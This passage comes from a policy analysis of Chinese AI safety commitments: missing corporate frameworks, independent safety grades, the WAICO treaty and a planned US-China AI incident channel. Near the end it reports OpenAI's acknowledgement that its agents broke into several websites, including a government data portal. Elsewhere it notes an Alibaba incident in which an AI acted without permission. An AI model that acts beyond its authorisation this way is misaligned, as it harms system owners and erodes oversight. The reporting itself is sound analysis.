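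The best evidence that China's pledges reflect concern about AI risk would be a state body asking companies to adopt a rule for when to stop, then enforcing it against a popular model. CAICT came closest when it recommended that signatories consult the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, which both contain thresholds. But it recommended them as examples of how to evaluate risk, and the signatories had not promised to stop at any particular level.

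## What the Chinese signatories have done since

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, but none did. It is harder to say whether companies have kept the Chinese Industry Commitments, because CAICT collected reports from the signatories but released only information too general to show what any one company does.

### The missing frameworks

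METR, an American research group that tests advanced models, tracks the frameworks that companies have published. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed all three Chinese companies as signatories without a published framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found no published framework from Zhipu, which it calls by its newer name, Z.ai. It also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, but neither company signed in Seoul. The index does not grade MiniMax or 01.AI.

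Without a framework, Zhipu has no published thresholds, so nobody outside the company can say how much help with a biological weapon it would consider too much, or whether it has decided.

A November 2025 indicator sheet from the Future of Life Institute contradicts this, recording that Zhipu had published a framework and was putting it into practice. The entry is probably a mistake, since METR did not find the framework a month later and the institute reversed the finding in 2026. The sheet's entries for Anthropic and xAI rest on what those companies told the institute in a survey, and Zhipu's may too. Zhipu may have been describing an internal policy, in which case it still broke its promise to publish one.

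### How the other Seoul signatories did

Several companies outside China also missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, all among the 20 Seoul signatories.

| Home of the company | Signatories | Published by December 2025 | Not among the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
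| Canada, France, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 6 | 3 | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM is a partial case, because METR notes that it did summarise its existing AI governance.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a policy, but three companies are too few to show that weak compliance is peculiar to China. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the eight signatories without a policy is about 5 percent (56 of the 1,140 possible trios). Much of that result comes from the American companies' higher publication rate. Six of the nine signatories from outside the United States had not published a policy, and if we draw three of those nine at random, the chance that none has published one is about 24 percent.

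American companies also have a growing legal reason to publish. California now requires large frontier developers to write a framework, post it online and follow it, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European deadlines. The institute found no binding rule in China on how companies should limit the most severe risks, only voluntary standards and official guidance. But law can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral has not published a framework even though it is based in Paris and European regulators favor such documents.

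A published framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will withhold a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026, Anthropic turned several of its binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't. Axios also reported the retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

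Elon Musk's company xAI has the opposite problem. It defines catastrophic misuse of AI numerically, as a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But the institute found that xAI had not specified who decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and one reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

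The Chinese companies are still behind. Outsiders can criticise Anthropic for weakening its promise because they can compare the old text with the new one, but Zhipu has published nothing that they could compare in this way.

### What CAICT collected and released

CAICT had asked the Chinese pledge's signatories to report by March 2025. That July, around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and the alliance launched a website with the results, briefly summarizing 43 common practices under the pledge's six commitments. Concordia AI judged the summaries "relatively generic" and found little detail about individual companies. Readers can't tell from the site, for example, whether DeepSeek uses the listed practices for protecting training data.

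The website also listed five new signatories, for a total of 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is known mainly for building frontier models. The start-up Moonshot, the most obvious absence from the original list, was not among them.

CAICT does not seem to have checked the reports before it published the summaries. In the announcement accompanying CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), CAICT names disclosure and "testing and verification" as the next steps, so verification was still only planned in July 2025. It mentions no penalty for a company that fails. CAICT would also be checking a scheme it runs itself, and it had already announced that foreign experts at the conference thought highly of the results.

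Even so, CAICT has asked companies in the Chinese scheme about their progress, whereas the Seoul text gives nobody that job and METR counts the frameworks on its own initiative. CAICT could also make the Chinese pledge firmer, if the ministry above it wanted that, by publishing each company's answers under the company's name. Outsiders could then see who is keeping the pledge. This would take almost no effort, so the anonymity of the summaries seems deliberate. CAICT may have promised the companies confidentiality to get honest answers, or it may have wanted to spare those with little to report.

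### Whether there was a second round of signing

The text of the expanded July 2025 pledge helps settle the dispute over DeepSeek's absence. AI Frontiers treated the pledge as a second round of signing, while a reader said it was a work plan and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was keeping the first pledge.

Neither description fits the document well. In CnAISDA's text, the association's own members launch the pledge, and none of them is a company. According to the announcement, CAICT, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute presented the pledge together. The announcement does not list companies that signed or declined.

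But this text lacks the tasks and dates that a work plan would set out. It consists of seven promises in the style of the original six. Concordia AI found that the first five are unchanged. The revised sixth adds the prevention of "frontier" risks, without defining "frontier", and drops the earlier mentions of AI agents and robots. In the new seventh, signatories promise to join international discussions and share good practice.

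CAICT most likely carried the existing signatories over to the new text. In its announcement, it talks about working with "the signing companies" to implement that text, as if they were already bound by it. The Future of Life Institute later made the same assumption and listed the Chinese companies it grades, including DeepSeek, as signatories of the July version. If CAICT did carry them over, DeepSeek did not refuse anything, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu did not actively agree to the new wording either.

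### How outside reviewers grade Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute published the most recent independent comparison. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades against fixed standards, and the institute averaged them on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0. The table gives the scores overall and for three of the six areas.

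| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

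The risk assessment column is the most informative about testing at release because it covers what companies did with their flagship models, such as testing for dangerous abilities or giving outsiders access before launch. All three Chinese companies and Mistral failed because they gave reviewers almost nothing to assess. None of the nine companies, including the leaders, had run a controlled trial on its graded model to measure how much it improves people's ability to cause harm, which would be the most direct way to settle the biological weapon case.

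A company with an F in this column may still have tested its models. Chinese developers must have public chatbots assessed before launch, and they may run further tests that they never publish. But the Chinese Industry Commitments call for disclosure of safety measures, so failing to disclose them still counts against the companies that signed.

The companies' models were rated better than their paperwork. On current harms, a category that combines safety benchmarks with the record of real incidents, Zhipu and Alibaba scored just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. Reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing how often its models behave in unintended ways and for properly handling an incident in which its AI acted without permission.

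Some companies seem to be keeping parts of the Chinese pledge. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, and reviewers slightly raised Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades because both have one. At Alibaba, the team that builds the Qwen models shares safety work with a company-wide security team. Reviewers also found some of Zhipu's arrangements for responding to incidents useful. The pledge may not have caused any of this, since a large technology company would probably have a safety team anyway.

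Since the institute's previous index, published in December 2025, Zhipu's overall grade has fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba's has stayed at D-. I would not read much into Zhipu's fall, because part of it may be a correction. The institute had credited the company in November with a framework that apparently did not exist.

The divide is older. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) already showed the top three American developers well ahead of a group that included Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but also Meta and xAI.

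The index has several known biases, and they do not all point the same way:

- **It rewards disclosure.** The institute admits that it can't easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to take company statements as true. This hurts companies that report to a regulator rather than to the public. Zhipu answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.
- **Some indicators favour Western companies.** They include taking part in the G7's reporting scheme and signing the European Union's code of practice.
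- **The correction for this may help Chinese companies.** The institute briefed reviewers on Chinese regulation, and it concedes that the three companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they live under rather than their own efforts.
- **The reviewers have views of their own.** One of the seven is Zeng Yi, who praised the Seoul Commitments at their launch and appears among CnAISDA's leaders. Individual grades are confidential, so nobody can check whether he was kinder or harsher to Chinese companies than the others were.
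- **Models change faster than the index.** DeepSeek released its V4 model after the institute had chosen its companies, and at least some of the grading concerns the older V3.2.

These biases could plausibly change a company's rating by about one grade, but they don't affect the finding that none of the three has published a framework.

### A Chinese framework with red lines

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the kind of document that Zhipu promised. It is meant for any developer of general-purpose models and covers the whole process from identifying a risk to deciding who is responsible for it.

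The framework sets two kinds of limit. Red lines mark risks that a developer should not accept, and early warning indicators are supposed to trip before a model reaches them. According to Concordia AI, they apply to seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

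The two organizations then tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against these limits, using Inspect, the testing software of Britain's safety institute. An AI Frontiers article reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluations were converging with American and British ones. The article calls the work a significant step but says China's testing is still far less developed than American and British testing.

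Companies have shown little sign of adopting the framework. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework of any kind by June 2026, and MiniMax and 01.AI had not published one by December 2025. Concordia AI calls the document China's first comprehensive framework of its type, but it is a co-author and therefore not a neutral judge.

The framework matters because it removes two excuses. A Chinese company can't easily claim that red lines are politically unacceptable, because a state-backed laboratory published some at a conference that the premier opened. It also can't say that a framework is too difficult to write, because a free one exists in China. The remaining explanation is that companies do not want to limit their own releases and no official has made them. This fits the advantage account better than the concern account, although it also fits a government that worries about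 severe risks but worries more about growth.

### Zhipu on the US Entity List

In January 2025, less than eight months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American technology. The department said that Zhipu and nine related companies advance China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Officials review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse them by default.

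*Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control* (Cash, 2025) reports that Zhipu "strongly opposes" the US decision to subject it to export controls and said the decision had no factual basis. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* reports that the company also said it already had the core technology it needed and had always developed AI to the highest safety standards. Zhipu has good reason to reassure its customers, so its claim that the listing would have little effect deserves some caution.

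Geopolitechs compared the listing with Zhipu's Seoul signature. The comparison weakens the view that signing safety pledges secures access to technology, because Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign and still lost access, and the published reasons do not mention its safety record. Washington apparently treated Zhipu's safety promises and its alleged military ties as separate questions. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) described the listing as a consequence of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government, which no promise to foreign governments would have changed.

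In the same notice, officials restored access for three Indian nuclear organizations by taking them off the list, partly because this would ease energy cooperation and suit the direction of the US–India partnership. India later joined Pax Silica. A committee of several departments can add a name to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a Chinese company would need far more than a good safety framework to get off it.

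In March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's debut in Paris, the United States also added one of the association's eight members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to its Entity List. According to AI Frontiers, the list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its unclear boundaries will probably discourage foreigners from technical exchanges. The restrictions may therefore make it harder to discuss safety with some of the Chinese institutions that work on it.

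Zhipu never published its framework. The listing came less than a month before the deadline and gave the company a grievance, but it may not be the reason, because MiniMax and 01.AI were not in the January notice and did not publish either.

Those two companies joined the Seoul Commitments about three weeks after Zhipu's listing, when they could see that signing had not protected it. They probably did not expect relief from American export controls, and more likely wanted a better reputation with customers elsewhere. By December 2025 they had not published the framework the commitments required, though they already had whatever benefit came from signing.

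## The Shanghai action plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

At Bletchley and Seoul, other governments wrote the texts and China decided whether to sign. In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Chinese officials could choose the subjects themselves. The World AI Conference released a 13-point plan for global AI governance, and the Chinese government proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan suggests what Beijing's priorities are when it controls the drafting. WAICO makes it possible to check whether a group led by China meets the standard that China applies to groups led by other countries.

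### The 13 points

The plan is a non-binding appeal to governments, companies, research institutes and individual citizens. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text. Its points fall roughly into four groups.

| Main subject | Points | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Development, use and access | 1–6, 9, 12 | Innovation, industry, data centres, open-source software, data, public services, help for developing countries |
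| Energy and the environment | 7 | Standards for energy and water use, low-power chips |
| Standards and international governance | 8, 11, 13 | Technical standards, the UN's role, dialogue among companies and researchers |
| Safety | 10 | Testing, risk classification, emergency response |

Eight of the 13 points are mainly about building AI, using it or helping more countries get it, though another reader might classify a few of them differently. Point 9, for example, encourages public bodies to adopt AI in healthcare, education and transport, but also to evaluate the security of those systems regularly.

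The help for developing countries is fairly concrete. Point 12 calls on leading AI countries to offer joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and "AI industry supply and demand docking activities", which appear to be events where sellers of AI meet buyers. Chinese companies would be among the obvious sellers. It also proposes platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that one country could accept another's test results. This would help governments that have no testing laboratories and spare Chinese exporters from repeating tests in every market.

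Point 5 of the plan calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive technical resources", which implies that some resources are too sensitive to share. This is awkward for Beijing, given its complaints about technology blockades. The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration the following year promised to protect "sensitive technologies" on much the same principle. The plan does not define "sensitive" or set out a procedure for deciding what qualifies. It also contains no complaint about exclusive groups, which makes it noticeably milder than the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The closest it comes is a call in point 2 to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers".

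### What the plan contains on safety

Point 10 is the only one devoted to safety, or "security" in the English translation. Its main proposals are these:

- Governments and others should "establish an artificial intelligence risk testing and assessment system".
- They should "explore classified and hierarchical management", which means sorting AI systems by type and level of risk and supervising the riskier ones more closely.
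- They should share information about threats and promote "the construction of emergency response mechanisms".
- They should explore ways to trace AI services, in order to prevent misuse.
- They should spend more on research that makes models safer and easier to interpret.

Suppose a company in one country publishes a model's weights, and researchers in another country find that the model gives an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. Under the plan, the researchers' government would share what it knew and some kind of emergency response would follow. But the plan doesn't assign anyone to receive the warning, set a deadline for passing it on, or require the company to withdraw the model. It also sets no threshold at which help with a weapon becomes intolerable.

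Point 10 is weak evidence of concern about severe risk because it does not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, although the plan lists "controllability" among its general aims. It also adds little to what Chinese officials had already said. The opening warning about "unprecedented risks and challenges" and the call for emergency response echo the Politburo's study session that April, and Wu Zhaohui had asked for risk-based testing at Bletchley. Point 10 does show that Beijing was willing to recommend its domestic policy to other countries.

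### From proposal to treaty

None of the plan's 13 points mentions WAICO. The plan refers to "platforms" for research, open-source software and the exchange of good practice, but describes them too vaguely to link them to WAICO. The government proposed the organization separately on the same day. El Financiero's *La ‘guerra fría’ de la IA* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang announced it, and Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) attributes the details to unnamed "sources involved in the matter".

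The sources said WAICO would deepen cooperation on innovation, help developing countries build their own AI industries, and align countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. They did not mention testing or emergencies, or present WAICO as a way to carry out point 10. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. These guidelines might eventually cover safety.

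The proposal took just under a year to become a signed treaty:

- In November 2025, Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea.
- In February 2026, President Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi, the Russian agency Interfax reports.
- In June, Beijing was stepping up its preparations and said that all parties were welcome, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).
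- On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai.
- On 30 and 31 July, eight more signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).
- On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision with no reservations, which Beijing Daily reprinted.
- On 9 November, the foreign ministry gave the number of founding members as 38.
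- Later that month, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin accepted the agreement for Russia by government decree, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

Most of the recruiting happened in private. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, writes that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing, although El Financiero notes that Pakistan's foreign ministry had said it would take part. Kazakhstan was more open than most, and its government posted the document online for public comment until 15 July, according to the Kazakh site Zakon.kz. Its minister signed the next day, which left little time for the comments to change the document.

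A treaty normally takes legal effect only after enough signatories have approved it domestically, so some reports that describe WAICO as established from July 2026 are right politically but not necessarily legally. Yicai reports that an official of China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the government was still working to turn WAICO into a functioning organization.

### What governments have said about the agreement

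*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the official Chinese summary of the agreement, under which WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO promotes cooperation and "global governance" on AI and is meant to ensure that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Russian and Kazakh summaries add some useful details, but all three focus on the organization's purposes and largely omit the rules that determine who controls it.

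| Subject | What the official statements contain |
|---|---|
| Aims | More cooperation, wider access to AI, and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI |
| Functions | Aligning technical standards, making systems work together, supporting open-source software |
| Scope | Civilian uses only, according to Kazakhstan |
| Accession | Chinese officials welcome any willing country; no procedure given |
| Voting | Not mentioned |
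| Funding | Not mentioned |
| Secretariat | A seat in Shanghai; nothing on its head or staff |
| Entry into force | Countries approve the agreement and notify China; no minimum number given |
| Safety duties | None mentioned |

The English wording of the aims and functions comes from the RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC is a regional communications body whose members include six of the first signatories, all former Soviet republics.

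Voting and funding rules matter most for judging whether China is seeking an advantage. If every member has one vote, a few dozen smaller countries could outvote China. If votes depend on financial contributions, China could probably block whatever it disliked. It can already block major decisions at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Beijing-based lender it helped found in 2015, because those decisions need three quarters of the votes and China holds about a quarter. Even with equal votes, China would still have influence, since a host that pays most of the budget can usually shape what the staff work on.

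Klerk.ru reports that China is also the depositary, so it keeps the original agreement and receives other countries' notices of approval. This role is routine for a host government and does not by itself give China any say over the organization's decisions. Klerk.ru also gives 26 November 2026 as the agreement's effective date, but the Russian decree took effect that day, so the site may have confused the two.

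Russia apparently expects the working arrangements to develop further. Its foreign ministry said it would help improve them so that they reflect the interests of all members, according to a TASS report carried by Rambler. This may suggest that Russia is not entirely content with the rules, although diplomats routinely say such things.

The restriction to civilian uses keeps military AI off the agenda. China had also declined to join the US-led declaration on military AI in 2023, so a civilian organization suits it, and presumably Russia too. The restriction need not prevent WAICO from working on severe risks, because a terrorist who misuses a public chatbot is using a civilian product. However, the summaries include no duty to do that work, such as a duty to test models before release or report accidents. The agreement may be binding, but as far as its signatories have described it, a member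 could fulfil it without making any AI system safer.

### Who joined

The Russian news agency RIA Novosti named all 29 first signatories in a report carried by 360.ru. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the car website Supercar Blondie, lists the same names in English.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
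| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These add up to 37 countries. Chinese officials count 38 but did not name the 38th when they announced that total, so the final column below allows for one more country.

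| Group | Countries in the group | Among the first 29 | Among the 37 named | Possible range for all 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Bletchley Declaration | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4–5 |
| Signed the San Francisco Declaration | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Belong to the G7 or the European Union | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |

The four Bletchley signatories are Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya. A random draw of 29 of the UN's 193 members would include around four Bletchley signatories on average. It would include none of the ten San Francisco signatories nearly one time in five, so their absence is not very striking.

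Chance does not explain the absence of rich democracies. The G7 and the European Union have 31 member countries between them, and a random draw of 37 countries would miss all of them less than once in a thousand tries. WAICO's rules, their own distrust of China or pressure from Washington may have kept them away.

However, WAICO's members include democracies with competitive elections, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, as well as dictatorships such as Belarus, Cuba and Laos. Indonesia and Kenya also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so they have accepted more on severe AI risks than WAICO's founder, China, which did not sign it. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, so at least some governments clearly see no need to choose a side.

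### Why they joined

The members that have explained why they joined mainly cite technology and influence. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's AI minister, said that countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and the chance to shape international rules. El Financiero reports that he saw WAICO as a move "from declarations to practical collaboration" and wanted to ensure that regulation did not slow innovation. According to Zakon.kz's summary, his government's explanation of the agreement mentions access to good practice and a smaller technology gap.

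Russia has a more commercial reason. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko noted that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models, and he expected membership to help sell Russian technology abroad, according to Interfax. He also said Russia wants transparent rules for "extraterritorial technologies", by which he probably meant products controlled from another country. Russia, Cuba and Iran have long faced American sanctions, so they have an obvious reason to want a supplier that Washington can't easily cut off.

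At the conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, which is useful to a small ministry but will not close the gap with the leading AI countries.

None of these governments gave fear of catastrophic AI as its reason for joining. They may still be concerned about it, and Indonesia and Kenya have signed texts on the subject. But their stated reasons suggest that China did not recruit them on the strength of its safety proposals. Governments that mainly want training, software and a say in the rules will judge WAICO by whether it provides them, and may have little patience if it spends its early years testing frontier models.

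### Whether WAICO is a small circle

Beijing objects to exclusive groups partly on the grounds that they choose members by ideology or alliance. WAICO's stated rules are fairly open by this standard. Chinese officials have said from the start that any willing government may join, and the eight countries that joined two weeks late still count as founding members. There is no public record of an applicant being refused.

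Many governments seem to have stayed out by choice. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives to the conference, far more than signed the agreement. Thailand's prime minister was due to attend, but Thailand is not among the 37 named signatories, although it could be the unnamed 38th. The United States has rejected global control of AI on principle, so its absence can be explained without assuming that it was excluded.

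However, inviting governments that will probably decline is weak evidence of openness. The founders agreed the rules before most other countries had any part in the organization, and a government that joins now must accept those rules. China objects to much the same position when Western governments write the text. The best test would be an application from a country that Beijing finds awkward, such as Japan. Admitting Japan on the same terms as Laos would make WAICO's claim to openness much stronger.

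Taiwan almost certainly could not join WAICO, because WAICO is an organization of states and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. This is a significant gap for an AI body, since Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. However, most of the UN institutions that WAICO claims to support also exclude Taiwan.

Foreign minister Wang Yi slightly weakened China's case on the day of the signing when he told Pakistan's foreign minister that China had promoted the organization together with "like-minded countries" (志同道合國家), according to 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. Britain's deputy prime minister had used nearly the same phrase at Bletchley to explain why some sessions might not be suitable for China, and Chinese officials would surely have noticed if an American had used it to describe Pax Silica. But Wang may have meant only that the founders shared an aim, and his remark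 did not bar anyone.

WAICO is least open to criticism on harm to outsiders, because none of its known functions withholds chips, software or data from countries that stay out. The main danger is that its members could adopt their own technical standards, and products from elsewhere might then not work in their markets. China's UN ambassador blamed small circles for this kind of split. The 2025 action plan, however, relies on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. So far, WAICO's declared rules look open and its membership looks selective, and nothing suggests that it mirrors Pax Silica.

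UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the organization its most valuable endorsement. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026) reports that he also praised China's experience with open-source models. His argument supports wider participation more than it supports WAICO itself. Thirty-eight countries are about a fifth of the UN's membership, so most nations are still not part of WAICO.

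Chinese state media make the supporters' case more directly. A commentary from CGTN (2025), China's international broadcaster, argued that WAICO sets no ideological conditions, unlike some Western-led processes. It described a "tiered and phased membership pathway" that would reward countries for committing to shared standards. If the final agreement contains such tiers, members may not all join on equal terms, which would count against the openness account. The commentary also acknowledged the difficulty of spreading China's state-led model of innovation without provoking an ideological confrontation, and of sharing algorithms without undermining intellectual property. A later CGTN report, *World AI Conference* (Wu, 2026), featured foreign guests in Shanghai who welcomed the organization, but a state broadcaster covering a state-backed conference was unlikely to seek out dissenting views.

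Critics see WAICO as a rival bloc, and El Financiero's headline calls it an alliance of China and Russia to fight the United States. A more careful criticism is that it draws attention away from the UN. China Economic Review, relaying Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". In the action plan, however, China had called the UN the "main channel" and supported two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Russia's foreign ministry says that WAICO should treat the UN as the central forum and assist negotiations there. Both descriptions can be accurate if WAICO's members use it to agree on positions before UN meetings, as Arindrajit Basu expected. That would be ordinary diplomacy, though less open than the discussion Beijing recommends.

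### What WAICO is likely to do first

Recent Chinese government statements give some idea of what WAICO will do first. According to Cao and Sun, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said after the ratification that WAICO would focus on "practical cooperation and capacity-building" for developing countries, so that all could share in AI's benefits. Wang Ruomeng, the planning agency official, spoke of aligning development strategies, rules and standards, and of promoting open-source AI. She also wanted quick results that ordinary people could see and use.

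This agenda fits both the openness account and the advantage account, because open-source models widen access but may also leave ministries dependent on Chinese software that is expensive to replace. It gives the concern account little support, because neither official mentioned testing models or reporting incidents in the reported remarks.

WAICO could still take up such work. The 2025 plan already proposes shared threat information and mutual recognition of safety tests, and an organization with a permanent staff would be well suited to run both. Members without their own laboratories might welcome a body that could test a model before their hospitals or power companies used it. China could show that it takes severe risks seriously by offering one of its own companies' models for the first such test.

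## Direct talks between China and the United States

China says that any willing country may join WAICO, but it has also pursued bilateral AI talks with two American presidents. It therefore does not object to every arrangement that leaves most countries out.

China and the United States took small steps in 2024. Their officials met in Geneva in May for the two governments' first dialogue on AI, which produced no joint text. In November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. This was sensible, but it probably required little concession from either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make the decision.

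Xi and Trump then met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the May visit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. The first specific commitments came in September.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Economic officials did much of the preparation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to VOA, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng talked about an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents. Bessent said the risks under discussion included AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups,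 the Arabic news site Arab48 reported.

Each government then published its own account of the summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are nearly identical. The two countries have a new dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and will set up a communication channel for incidents.

The two accounts differ only in minor ways, so there is little doubt about what the two sides agreed. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the leaders agreed on that term, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and Beijing promised it "in" that month. But neither text defines an incident or names the office that would receive a warning.

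The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### How an incident channel would work

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* illustrates why the two countries might need a way to communicate directly. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

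With a working channel, the response might go like this:

1. An American developer finds that its agents have broken into a Chinese power company's network, and tells the US government.
2. Washington decides that this counts as an incident and notifies the agreed office in Beijing, with enough technical detail for Chinese engineers to find the agents and shut them out.
3. Beijing compares the warning with its own evidence and decides whether to believe that the intrusion was an accident.
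4. The two offices stay in contact until the agents have stopped, and Beijing holds off on retaliating.

Most of this depends on details that neither government has published. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. The third step may be the hardest even with good definitions, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Speed matters a lot because a warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything.

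The channel was not operating in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent expected them to use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other. On the day of the leaders' meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* said the two sides were due to settle the details in the following days. By the end of the month, neither government was known to have announced that the channel had opened. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting or whether the two governments counted the leaders' conversation as that exchange.

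Two months is a short time to set up a system of this kind, so the delay doesn't show bad faith on either side. China and the United States have agreed to build the channel but have not yet built it.

### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

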